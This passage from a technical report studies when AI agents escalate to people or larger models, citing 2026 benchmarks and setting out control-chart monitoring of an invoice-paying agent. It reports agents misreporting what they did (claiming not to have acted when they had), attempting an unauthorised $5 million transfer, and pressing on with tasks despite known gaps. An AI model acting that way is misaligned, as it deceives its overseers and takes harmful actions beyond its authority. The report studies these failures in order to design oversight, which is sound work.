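Shaikh published three predictions before the test. The first was that escalating partway through would beat other ways of choosing between the models at equal cost. Escalating partway reached about 75% accuracy with 30% fewer tokens than letting the junior model finish every answer before deciding. The second was that the running estimate would become better at separating good answers from bad ones. Its AUROC rose from 0.51, hardly better than guessing, to 0.76 at the end. Shaikh counts both as confirmed but did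 not test the third, that the advantage shrinks as calibration gets worse.

The first confirmation is only partial, because the test left out the router named in the prediction, which picks a model before work begins. The savings are also less certain than they look, because the comparison counts tokens from the larger and smaller models equally. Shaikh used a constant threshold instead of the full optimal-stopping rule, so nobody has yet measured what that rule adds on real models.

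### When the senior is a person

A larger model responds within seconds at any hour, but a person may not respond until Monday. If waiting would lose the company a $40 early-payment discount, escalating costs $46 and the threshold falls from 92% to 59%. The agent would then pay an invoice with a 40% chance of error instead of waiting. Paying is the right choice on average for ordinary errors, but the hard limits must still apply at the weekend.

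A tired reviewer has a lower q, which also lowers the threshold. The reviewer's hours are also limited, so when the agent has many disputes open, escalating one may use time that a worse case will need an hour later. The designer can account for this by adding a penalty to every escalation and raising it until the expected number of escalations fits the hours available.

Shaikh's escalation is also final, whereas a person can answer one question and hand the task back. This reduces the downside of asking early, but each question interrupts somebody's work, and several short questions about one dispute may be more disruptive than a single complete one.

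Whoever takes over also inherits what the agent has done. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) studied coding tasks in which a stronger model continued a weaker one's work. Given the full history, the stronger model recovered less than half of its usual quality advantage. Removing the weaker model's history improved quality more than shortening it did. The study tested only models, but a human reviewer can also get stuck in someone else's reasoning. A sensible handover would start with the original request, the evidence and a list of completed actions, and end with the agent's theory.

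### Detecting when a run goes wrong

Wald's test is designed to decide whether a run was good or bad from the start, but many runs begin well and then go wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. This suggests a monitor would have time to react. But the sample contained only failures, so it can't show how often similar contradictions appear in successful runs.

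A CUSUM suits this problem because it adds up evidence but never lets the total fall below zero, so a long good start can't hide a later change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied it within a single answer to find when a language model starts making things up. The data were 2,700 answers, 943 of which contained passages that people had marked as hallucinated. For each token, the detectors received 33 measurements, such as the model's probabilities and whether the source text supported the sentence.

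Itkin estimates that each hallucinated token supplies about 3.5 units of evidence on average, measured as the logarithm of Wald's ratio. Limiting false alarms to one per 100 tokens takes ln 100 = 4.6 units, so even the best detector needs about 4.6/3.5 = 1.3 tokens to detect a hallucination. This theoretical minimum is rough, because the formula is exact only when false alarms are extremely rare and it treats neighbouring tokens as independent.

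| Detector, at one false alarm per 100 tokens | Average delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with simple Gaussian model | about 41 tokens | not reported |
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Non-linear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The simple CUSUM did worst because it assumed that each measurement follows a bell curve and varies independently of the others. With 33 measurements, the errors from these assumptions add up, and further measurements made it slower. The recurrent network instead learned its evidence score from labelled examples. Most of its advantage over the linear detector came from a better score for each token, and accumulating evidence over time contributed about a quarter. A designer with limited time should therefore improve the score first.

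Even the best detector here is far from usable as an escalation rule. The average delay is 56 to 66 tokens if a missed onset counts as a delay to the end of the answer. A hallucinated passage averages about 11 tokens, so many alarms would come after the false claim was complete. The answers average about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means roughly one in every sound answer. A person could not review that many false alarms, though an automatic second check might.

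Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a CUSUM to detect a favorable change, the abrupt switch a model often makes from wavering between answers to settling on one. Accuracy was below 20% before the switch and above 60% after it. They used the signal to stop the reasoning early and save tokens. A designer could also escalate when the model reaches its usual limit without settling. The signal alone isn't enough to approve a decision, because a model that has settled may still be wrong.

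### Asking early or asking late

An agent that asks early wastes little work if the answer changes the plan, but one that waits has more evidence and may find the answer itself. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, by Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), measured the effect of delay by removing a piece of information from each task and supplying it after 10% to 90% of the expected number of steps. The table gives the share of short tool-using tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

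| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Which data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

Information about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through a task. Information about the data helped less at first but lost its value more slowly, probably because agents could find some of it by exploring. Each row is based on fewer than 30 combinations of task and model. Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarification after the midpoint is worse than no clarification, but their own software-repair tasks contradict this, since supplying the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%.

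The experiment gave the agent correct answers without a request or a penalty, so it measured the harm from delay but not the benefit of waiting. Shaikh's test gives some idea of that benefit, since the junior could hardly tell its good answers from its bad ones at the start. But if the junior waits too long, the senior may be unable to rescue the task. *TACIT-Switch* (2026), which studies when to hand a task to a larger model, points out that when past data show a handover would not have helped, the agent may have been doing fine or the task may already have been beyond saving. A designer who learns the timing from such data has to separate these cases, for example by letting the senior take over some past runs at several points.

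The best time to ask therefore depends on the question. If the invoice agent doesn't know which of two subsidiaries should pay, and the delivery note can't settle it, the agent should ask at the first step. If it is unsure whether the goods arrived, it should first check the warehouse record and email the warehouse, because either may resolve the doubt for a few cents. If it is still unsure when it is otherwise ready to pay, it should escalate before paying.

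## How well agents judge when to ask

The invoice agent can ask early about the two subsidiaries only if it notices that it doesn't know which one should pay. A designer can give the agent a way to ask questions and trust it to notice, or write external rules that stop it whether or not it notices. Several tests from 2026 help with this choice.

### Missing facts and missing permission

An agent may need to ask a person for a fact, such as which subsidiary should pay, or for permission, such as whether it may pay into a new bank account. It may need permission even when it knows every relevant fact. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) scores the two kinds of question separately because they call for different fixes.

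Different reasons for asking call for different triggers. A search that finds nothing, or two sources that disagree, can show that a fact is missing. Designers can seldom list these gaps in advance, because many appear only once the work is under way. The agent's own uncertainty is useful evidence of such gaps, and a little more searching may make the question unnecessary.

For a risky action, the trigger should be a hard limit, because confidence doesn't give an agent authority to act. An agent that is 99% sure a new account is genuine still needs permission to pay into it, and more searching can't replace that permission.

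### A test with planted gaps

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured how well agents notice missing facts. Their employer, Scale AI, sells training data and tests for AI models. They planted 1,131 gaps in 150 database tasks and 150 software tasks, three to five per task. About 42% of the gaps were missing values, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. One task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

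Agents could call a tool named ask_human, which used a language model to compare each question with the list of planted gaps. If the question targeted one of the gaps, the tool returned the answer. Otherwise it returned "irrelevant question".

The main score, Ask-F1, combines two shares. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a planted gap, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve:

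Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its score, the harmonic mean of the two, is only 14.5%.

This formula discourages asking too many questions, but it ignores what questions and errors cost. Suppose a task has five gaps, each question costs $6, and each unresolved gap costs $120. An agent that asks 20 questions and resolves all five gaps has an Ask-F1 of 40% and costs $120. An agent that asks two questions and resolves two gaps scores higher, at 57%, but costs $372. A company should therefore look at precision and recall separately and apply its own costs.

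The table gives the results for the four models in the main experiment. A model counts as solving a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Databases** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
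| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The fall in solved tasks is steep partly because of the study's design. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of finding each database gap, it would find all four in about 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts on about 37% of tasks. It actually solved 39%. The same calculation comes within three percentage points of the actual result in six of the eight rows.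 In the other two, the OpenAI models on databases solved more tasks than this calculation gives, perhaps by guessing. Recall is therefore a better guide than the share of tasks solved to how often an agent notices a gap.

Telling the agent to ask all its questions at the start would not have helped much. When Claude Opus 4.6 could see the database request but not explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, since many were visible in the request itself.

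### How the models failed

Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by type. The OpenAI models mostly failed by forming a wrong belief early and acting on it confidently. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to find "stable economic conditions", even though the column did not exist in the live database according to the business notes. These models asked fewer than two questions per task, so having a tool for asking questions hardly changed their failures.

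Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but many were too broad to match a specific piece of missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Among runs where Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up, Trinh and colleagues report this behavior in nine of the 20 (45%) where it had no way to ask and eight of the 20 where it had a tool for asking. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that noticing missing information and asking about it are separate skills.

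Every model had low recall on the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill gaps with common defaults. An invoice agent could similarly assume 30-day payment terms because most suppliers use them.

### Newer models

These results are already out of date. In early December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* included these scores, which appear to be the share of all 300 tasks solved when the model had to ask:

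| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT 6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.3% |
| GPT 5.4 | 9.7% |

The margins of error are four to six points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 24% in the paper, so the test conditions have probably changed. The scores are therefore comparable only within this list. Even so, the top models now solve roughly as many tasks by asking as the older models solved when given every fact.

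The list doesn't show how many needless questions the top models ask, and 200 of the 300 tasks are public, so newer models may have seen them in training. The score also allows three attempts, while an invoice agent normally gets one. By the same rough calculation as before, a model that finds about four gaps in five on each attempt could score 80%. That would be a large improvement on Claude Opus 4.6, but the model would still be guessing on about one gap in five.

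### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives points for what it does. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also earned between 0 and 1 point, equal to the share of gaps it had found.

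These rewards imply a threshold for asking. In a task with four gaps, a useful question earns 0.3 plus another 0.25 at the end, and a useless one loses 0.1. If a question has a chance p of being useful, asking raises the expected reward when 0.55p is greater than 0.1(1 − p), or when p is above about 15%. For the invoice agent, the break-even chance is 5%. To train for that threshold, the designer would make the total reward for a useful question 19 times the penalty for a useless one, instead of 5.5 times.

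Training used 120 tasks in each field and testing used another 30. Precision, recall and the share of solved tasks all rose. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, though less than training in the same field. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect what it cannot resolve alone. They may be right, but the same annotation process produced the gaps in both fields and the same kind of automatic judge answered the questions, so the model could have partly learned what sort of question the judge accepts.

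A more serious problem is that every task in HiL-Bench contained at least three gaps. An agent trained on these tasks has no reason to learn that some tasks need no questions, though most invoices need none. The benchmark also assumes that someone is always free to answer immediately and correctly. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) starts from the more realistic case of two coding agents that need the same person at the same time.

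### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated workplaces. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task has a single change that makes acting wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask. For the invoice agent, the bank account on the invoice might match the supplier file in the first task and differ from it in the second.

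There were eight kinds of change. Five could be detected from the request or the list of tools: a missing detail, an ambiguous action, conflicting instructions, unusually high stakes, or a missing tool. The other three, a failed tool, conflicting evidence and a new risk, appeared during the work.

An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right, which is at most 25%.

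Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the most pairs right (59.5%), followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%), and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but held back in only 59.1% of the tasks that called for holding back. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting.

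The agent should hold back in half the tasks in this test, a far larger share than in an accounts department. If 25 of 1,000 invoices should go to a person, an agent with the average rates above would wrongly pay about 10 of those 25. It would also fail to pay about 190 of the 975 sound invoices, which would probably annoy the company before the wrong payments did.

The models were best at noticing that they lacked a tool (67% of pairs) and worst at noticing conflicting evidence (28%). They often saw the problem and carried on. In 74% of the failures where the trigger appeared during the work, it was already in a tool's output. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

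Models correctly held back in 58.5% of cases where the task changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of cases where it only produced a report. They should be more careful with the first kind. Three models tried to transfer $5 million from a simulated bank account, and the transfer failed only because the balance was too low. A hard limit of $10,000 per payment would also have stopped it.

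In 2.6% of the tasks that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had not. A company that counts escalations from the agent's messages would record these cases as successes, so it should use the action log instead.

Each model attempted each task only once. Software generated the tasks, although three human reviewers rated 94–98% of a sample as well designed. Newer models have replaced nearly all of the 17 models tested and may do better. Better problem-solving alone won't guarantee improvement, because models that solved the first task of a pair were, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the second.

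AgentAbstain treats a refusal and a question as equally correct and ends the test there, so it doesn't measure whether the question was good or whether the agent could use the answer. It also provides little information about delay, which *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) measures better. That paper marks the point at which a coding agent has enough evidence that it cannot get past a fault. It counts stopping earlier as a premature handoff and continuing to make fruitless calls afterward as over-persistence.

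### Saying and doing

Pochampally's results are a reason not to test an agent by showing it a proposed action and asking whether it would check with the user first. The study used 156 short scenarios and ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. In one part, the models judged a proposed action. In another, they received 48 of the same scenarios as tasks, where they had to use tools and could ask the user.

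Every model asked less often when it acted than when it judged. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% when judging to 4.2% when acting. The acting version also didn't show the proposed action or mention permission, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the drop.

The two studies appear to conflict. When models judged actions in Pochampally's scenarios, making an action irreversible reduced how often they chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points. Liu and colleagues found that models carrying out tasks were barely more cautious about actions that change something than about actions that don't. Models may know that irreversible actions deserve care but not apply this in the middle of a task. The studies also compared different things, since many changes are reversible. In addition, about half of Pochampally's scenario pairs testing stakes or reversibility differed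 in some other way too.

Agreement with human labels can be misleading as well. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looks for risk words and phrases about missing information. It agreed with three student annotators on 69% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But across the 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, the rule's decision changed in only nine.

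Models did far better with explicit written rules. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them with 97–100% accuracy, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. They also decided correctly at all 17 points taken from simulated shop tasks. A rule such as "Ask before paying a new supplier" only requires the model to read the facts of the case, while "Ask if you are less than 95% sure" requires it to know how likely it is to be wrong. These results are therefore consistent with the earlier finding that models often ignore a stated cost or confidence threshold.

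### What usage data can show

The tests above use invented tasks, but Anthropic has data from 500,000 real interactive sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%.

Anthropic takes the first result as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. We can't tell from the data whether it is, because nobody counted the moments when it should have asked. Suppose 100 simple tasks contain 10 such moments and the agent asks 8 questions, while 100 complex tasks contain 60 and it asks 20. It asks two and a half times as often on the complex tasks, but it asks at no more than a third of the moments when it should, compared with up to 80%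 on the simple ones.

An agent can ask more often on hard tasks without knowing which of them will go wrong. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that recent agents are better calibrated than earlier ones but not clearly better at telling the tasks they will solve from those they won't.

The interruption rate is no better as a test, because users can't interrupt mistakes they don't notice. The reasons for interrupting are more informative. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and Claude presumably should have asked about some of these. When Claude stopped on its own, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get approval (11%). Claude itself classified the reasons for both the interruptions and its own stops.

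Claude Code has also changed since Anthropic collected these figures. In August 2026, auto mode became the default on several plans. It lets tasks run longer without interruption, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

### Dividing the work

The evidence supports setting rules for risky actions from outside the agent, because the tested agents were no more careful when an action had consequences. Models follow clear written instructions well, but Pochampally tested written rules without an attacker trying to persuade the model to break them. Instructions can therefore supplement the hard limits in the payment software but not replace them.

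Missing facts are different because no outside rule can list them all. Software should check for the simple ones, such as an empty order number or two records that disagree, because models handled conflicting evidence badly. The agent has to notice the rest. The rapid improvement on HiL-Bench is a good reason to let a current model ask its own questions, and a designer who tested GPT-5.4 and gave up should test again. The case threshold still has to cover the gaps the agent doesn't notice.

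Questions about permission and questions about timing also need different replies. When Pochampally's agents asked a simple permission question and received "Yes, go ahead with that action", they went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. When they asked about timing, they went ahead only a third of the time after the same reply, because it didn't answer the question. An escalation screen therefore needs a text box as well as an approve button.

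## Choosing a control chart and its alarm limit

The rules so far cover single payments and tasks. To find out whether the agent's work as a whole has got worse, the company needs to chart its audit results and decide how bad they must be to raise an alarm. The daily count described earlier raises an alarm at four wrong payments in 50, but it uses only that day's results. A chart that also uses earlier results can detect a small decline sooner without raising more false alarms.

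### What each chart remembers

A Shewhart chart uses only the latest point and raises an alarm when that point is more than three standard deviations from the usual mean. Ten points in a row at two standard deviations above the mean would raise no alarm, although such a run would almost never happen by chance.

An EWMA chart (short for exponentially weighted moving average) blends each new point with a fading memory of the old ones:

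new z = λ × x + (1 − λ) × old z

With λ = 0.2, the newest point has 20% of the weight, the one before it 16% and the one before that 12.8%, so the last three points have about half the total weight. Averaging smooths out chance variation, which allows tighter limits. After the first few points, the limits settle at μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)), where the designer chooses L. With λ = 0.2, the square root is one third, so if L is 3, the limits are one standard deviation from the mean instead of three.

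A CUSUM adds up the deviations:

new C = max(0, old C + (x − μ)/σ − k)

The CUSUM raises an alarm when its sum C reaches h. Subtracting the allowance k at each step pulls the sum back to zero while the process behaves normally. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift the designer wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. This sum detects only increases, so detecting decreases requires a second sum in the other direction. Each sum gives equal weight to all data since it was last at zero and no weight to earlier data. JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* describes this less exactly, as weighting all past data equally.

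*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, runs all three charts on the same simulated data. The first seven points come from the usual process and the next eight from one whose mean is about 1.3σ higher. None of those eight falls outside the Shewhart limits, but the EWMA raises an alarm at the third and the CUSUM at the fifth. A CUSUM also gives a rough estimate of when the change happened, which was probably soon after the sum was last at zero. The invoice company could use that date to decide which payments to recheck, though in the chapter's data the estimate is six points too early.

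### Average run lengths

One simulated run proves little, so designers compare average run lengths. The same chapter gives these for normally distributed measurements:

| Shift in the mean | Shewhart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.2) | EWMA (λ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
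| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 4σ | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

After a shift of 1σ, the Shewhart chart takes about four times as long to signal as the CUSUM, even though it raises more false alarms. For shifts of 3σ or more, it is slightly faster. The CUSUM and the EWMA with λ = 0.2 perform almost the same, so choosing between them is mostly a matter of convenience. A larger λ makes an EWMA behave more like a Shewhart chart. For the invoice agent, a rise in wrong payments from 2% to 5% moves the daily count by about 1.5σ, which is in the range where charts that use past observations, such as the CUSUM and EWMA, detect the shift sooner.

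Run lengths vary widely around their average. The daily invoice count raises a false alarm about every 56 days on average, but there is a 30% chance of one in the first 20 days. In the degraded state, it takes 4.2 days on average to raise an alarm, but about one time in 15 it raises none in the first ten days. Crowder, in *An introduction to the Bernoulli CUSUM*, recommends looking at the whole distribution of run lengths as well as its average. Otherwise, a manager who expects an alarm within four days and doesn't get one will conclude too early that nothing is wrong.

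### Scoring each audited payment

A Bernoulli CUSUM updates after every pass-or-fail result, so the company doesn't have to wait until the end of the day to count errors. Reynolds and Stoumbos showed in 1999 that it detects a change in an error rate substantially faster than a Shewhart chart of grouped results, and also faster than a CUSUM of grouped results. ISO's *Control charts* (2021), the international standard on CUSUM methods, covers pass-or-fail data as well as measurements.

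The score for each audited payment is the logarithm of Wald's ratio, so the chart can add scores where Wald's test multiplied:

- wrong payment: ln(0.05 ÷ 0.02) = +0.916
- correct payment: ln(0.95 ÷ 0.98) = −0.031

About 30 correct payments cancel one wrong one, so the sum tends to climb when the error rate is above 3.3% and to fall when it is below. Four wrong payments are never enough to reach the alarm limit of h = 4, because they add up to only 3.67. Five are enough if no more than 18 correct payments come between them, and six are needed if there are 19 to 48.

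At a 2% error rate, the average score is −0.0121 per audit, and at 5% it is +0.0163. The standard approximation uses these two figures:

- audits between false alarms ≈ (e^h − h − 1) ÷ 0.0121
- audits needed to detect the rise ≈ (h − 1 + e^−h) ÷ 0.0163

At h = 4, this gives a false alarm every 4,100 audits, or 82 days, and a delay of 185 audits, or 3.7 days. At an extra $3,600 a day, the delay costs about $13,000.

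### Correcting for overshoot

The approximation assumes that the sum is exactly 4 when the alarm comes, but a wrong payment might take it from 3.9 to 4.8. The 0.8 above the limit is called overshoot. Ignoring it has the same effect as assuming a slightly lower limit, so the approximation underestimates both the time to a false alarm and the time to detection.

The designer can calculate average run lengths exactly by listing every value that the sum can take and the chance of moving from each value to every other. The matrix R contains these chances, except those for moves that raise an alarm. The average run lengths from all the starting values are then (I − R)⁻¹1, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. In *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM Control*, Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues apply this method to a chart designed to detect a rise from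 1% to 2.5%. The exact average is 29,249 items between false alarms and 527 items to detect the rise. The approximation would give about 21,300 and 485, which is 27% too low for the interval between false alarms and 8% too low for the detection delay.

For the invoice agent at h = 4, the same method gives a false alarm every 5,750 audits, or 115 days, instead of every 82 days. The delay is 206 audits, or 4.1 days, and costs about $14,800. The table accounts for overshoot and compares the CUSUM with daily counts at three alarm limits.

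| Chart | False alarm every | Delay after a rise to 5% | Extra loss before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily count, alarm at 3 | 13 days | 2.2 days | $7,800 |
| CUSUM, h = 2 | 12 days | 1.8 days | $6,400 |
| CUSUM, h = 3 | 39 days | 2.9 days | $10,500 |
| Daily count, alarm at 4 | 56 days | 4.2 days | $15,000 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 115 days | 4.1 days | $14,800 |
| Daily count, alarm at 5 | 312 days | 9.7 days | $34,700 |
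| CUSUM, h = 5 | 325 days | 5.3 days | $19,200 |

The CUSUM at h = 4 is about as fast as the usual daily count and raises half as many false alarms. Its advantage grows as the company tolerates fewer false alarms. At roughly one false alarm every 320 days, it detects the problem more than four days earlier than the daily count and saves about $15,500. At one false alarm about every two weeks, the difference is less than half a day, and a manager might reasonably prefer the daily count because it is easier to explain.

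The CUSUM figures apply when audits arrive throughout the day and the chart updates after each one. If the auditor enters all 50 results in the evening, the delay grows by about half a day, which eliminates CUSUM's advantage in the fastest pair and reduces it in the others.

In published comparisons, the CUSUM also detects changes sooner. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, compared a Bernoulli CUSUM with a count of faults in every 100 items. Neighbouring items were slightly correlated, and both methods raised a false alarm about once in 17,000 items. When the fault rate rose from 1% to 2.5%, the CUSUM took an average of 473 items to detect the change, while the count took 871.

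After a large rise, to 30%, the count took 63 items to raise an alarm and the CUSUM took 18. The count was slower mainly because it waited for each group of 100 to finish. When it could raise an alarm as soon as it reached its limit, it took only 16 items. A company that keeps the daily count should therefore tell its auditor to report the fourth wrong payment immediately instead of waiting for the day's count to finish. For normally distributed measurements, as in the table above, a designer might run a Shewhart chart beside the CUSUM to catch large jumps. For pass-or-fail audits, the CUSUM detects both sizes of change quickly enough that a second chart is unnecessary.

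### What the optimality results guarantee

Ewan Page of the University of Cambridge introduced both the CUSUM chart and the average run length, a way to judge it, in 1954. Gary Lorden produced the first optimality result for the chart in 1971, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work.

Lorden asked which chart has the smallest worst-case delay among those whose average time to a false alarm is at least γ. The worst case covers both the time of the change and the observations before it. For a CUSUM, the worst case occurs when the sum is zero at the moment of change, because the chart has then accumulated no evidence. Lorden proved that the CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the theoretical minimum as false alarms become rarer. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion, even when false alarms are not extremely rare.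 *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) surveys both results.

The proofs rest on assumptions that an agent may not satisfy:

- Each observation is independent of the others, as *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) notes in restating the 1986 theorem.
- The designer knows the distribution of the data both before and after the change.
- The change is sudden and lasts until somebody responds.
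- The aim is to minimize the worst-case delay.

The design also assumes that the error rate after a change is known, but nobody knows in advance whether a bad update will push the invoice agent's rate to 4% or 9%. Saccucci and colleagues designed a chart for a rise from 1% to 2.5%. It needs 158 items to detect a rise to 5%, but 2,847 to detect a rise to 1.5%. The usual advice is therefore to design for the smallest rise worth stopping, since the chart will detect larger ones sooner. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) formalises this by designing the CUSUM for the least favourable pair of distributions that the designer considers possible. The resulting chart takes longer to detect a change than one designed for the true distributions.

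The usual formula for k is optimal under the worst-case criterion, but designers are unlikely to lose much by relying on it under a different one. Bourke (2021), in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process*, measured the average delay when a change interrupts a chart that has been running for some time. Other values of k shortened this delay in all 90 combinations that Bourke tried for each of two kinds of shift, but by 10% at most. The largest gains came with small shifts and frequent false alarms.

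The theory's limiting formulas can be far off when used to set the alarm limit. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) states Lorden's lower bound on the detection delay as ln γ ÷ D, where D is the average score per observation after the change. Itkin's minimum delay for detecting hallucinations came from the same formula, which is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. At one false alarm per 5,750 audits, the formula gives a supposed minimum of 532 audits, but the CUSUM needs only 206.

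The matching rule for the alarm limit has the same weakness. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes* (2024) gives it as h = ln(1/α), where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms per observation. For a rate of one in 5,750, h is 8.7. With that limit, the chart would take almost ten days instead of four to detect the degraded state, and false alarms would be far rarer than the company asked for. It is much better to calculate the run lengths directly and choose h from the result.

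### Run rules and their price

Before computers made sums easy, factories added run rules to the Shewhart chart so that it took earlier points into account. These rules raise an alarm for a suspicious pattern even if every point is inside the limits. Common patterns are nine points in a row on the same side of the centre line, six in a row that keep rising, or two out of three beyond 2σ on the same side. The programming agent Claude Code has a similar rule, which reacts to three blocked actions in a row.

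Each added rule causes more false alarms. In a stable process with a symmetric distribution, nine points in a row fall on the same side of the center line about once in 511 points, as often as a fair coin gives nine equal results in a row. Three-sigma limits raise a false alarm once in 370 points, and the two rules together raise one about every 215. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that run rules "dramatically decrease" the time between false alarms and recommends a CUSUM or an EWMA for routine monitoring. It says the patterns are still useful in an initial study of a process, where they can hint at the cause of a problem.

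A run rule can still be worth adding when the data suit it. Suppose the invoice company keeps its daily alarm at four wrong payments and adds an alarm for two consecutive days with at least three each. The time between false alarms drops from 56 days to 47, and the average delay in detecting the degraded state drops from 4.2 days to 3.6. But a CUSUM with the same rate of false alarms would take about 3.1 days. A company that cannot run a CUSUM should add one such rule and calculate the combined rate of false alarms before adding another.

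### Setting the alarm limit from costs

The designer still has to choose h. Documentation from SAS, the statistics software company, lists three approaches: setting the average run lengths, setting the error probabilities, or minimizing costs. The first is the most common. The designer picks a tolerable rate of false alarms, perhaps two a year, and accepts the resulting delay in detection. Picking that rate still involves a guess about costs.

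Acheson Duncan made those costs explicit in 1956, in a method now called economic design. Duncan's model includes how often the process goes wrong and the costs of each hour in the bad state, of looking for a cause that doesn't exist, and of taking samples. It then finds the sample size, the time between samples and the control limits that together give the best financial result. Duncan worked with Shewhart charts of averages, but the same reasoning applies to a CUSUM.

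Suppose the invoice agent degrades twice in a year of 250 working days, and each false alarm takes $1,000 of staff time to investigate. With 50 audits a day, the yearly costs are:

| Alarm limit h | False alarms a year | Cost of false alarms | Losses before real alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
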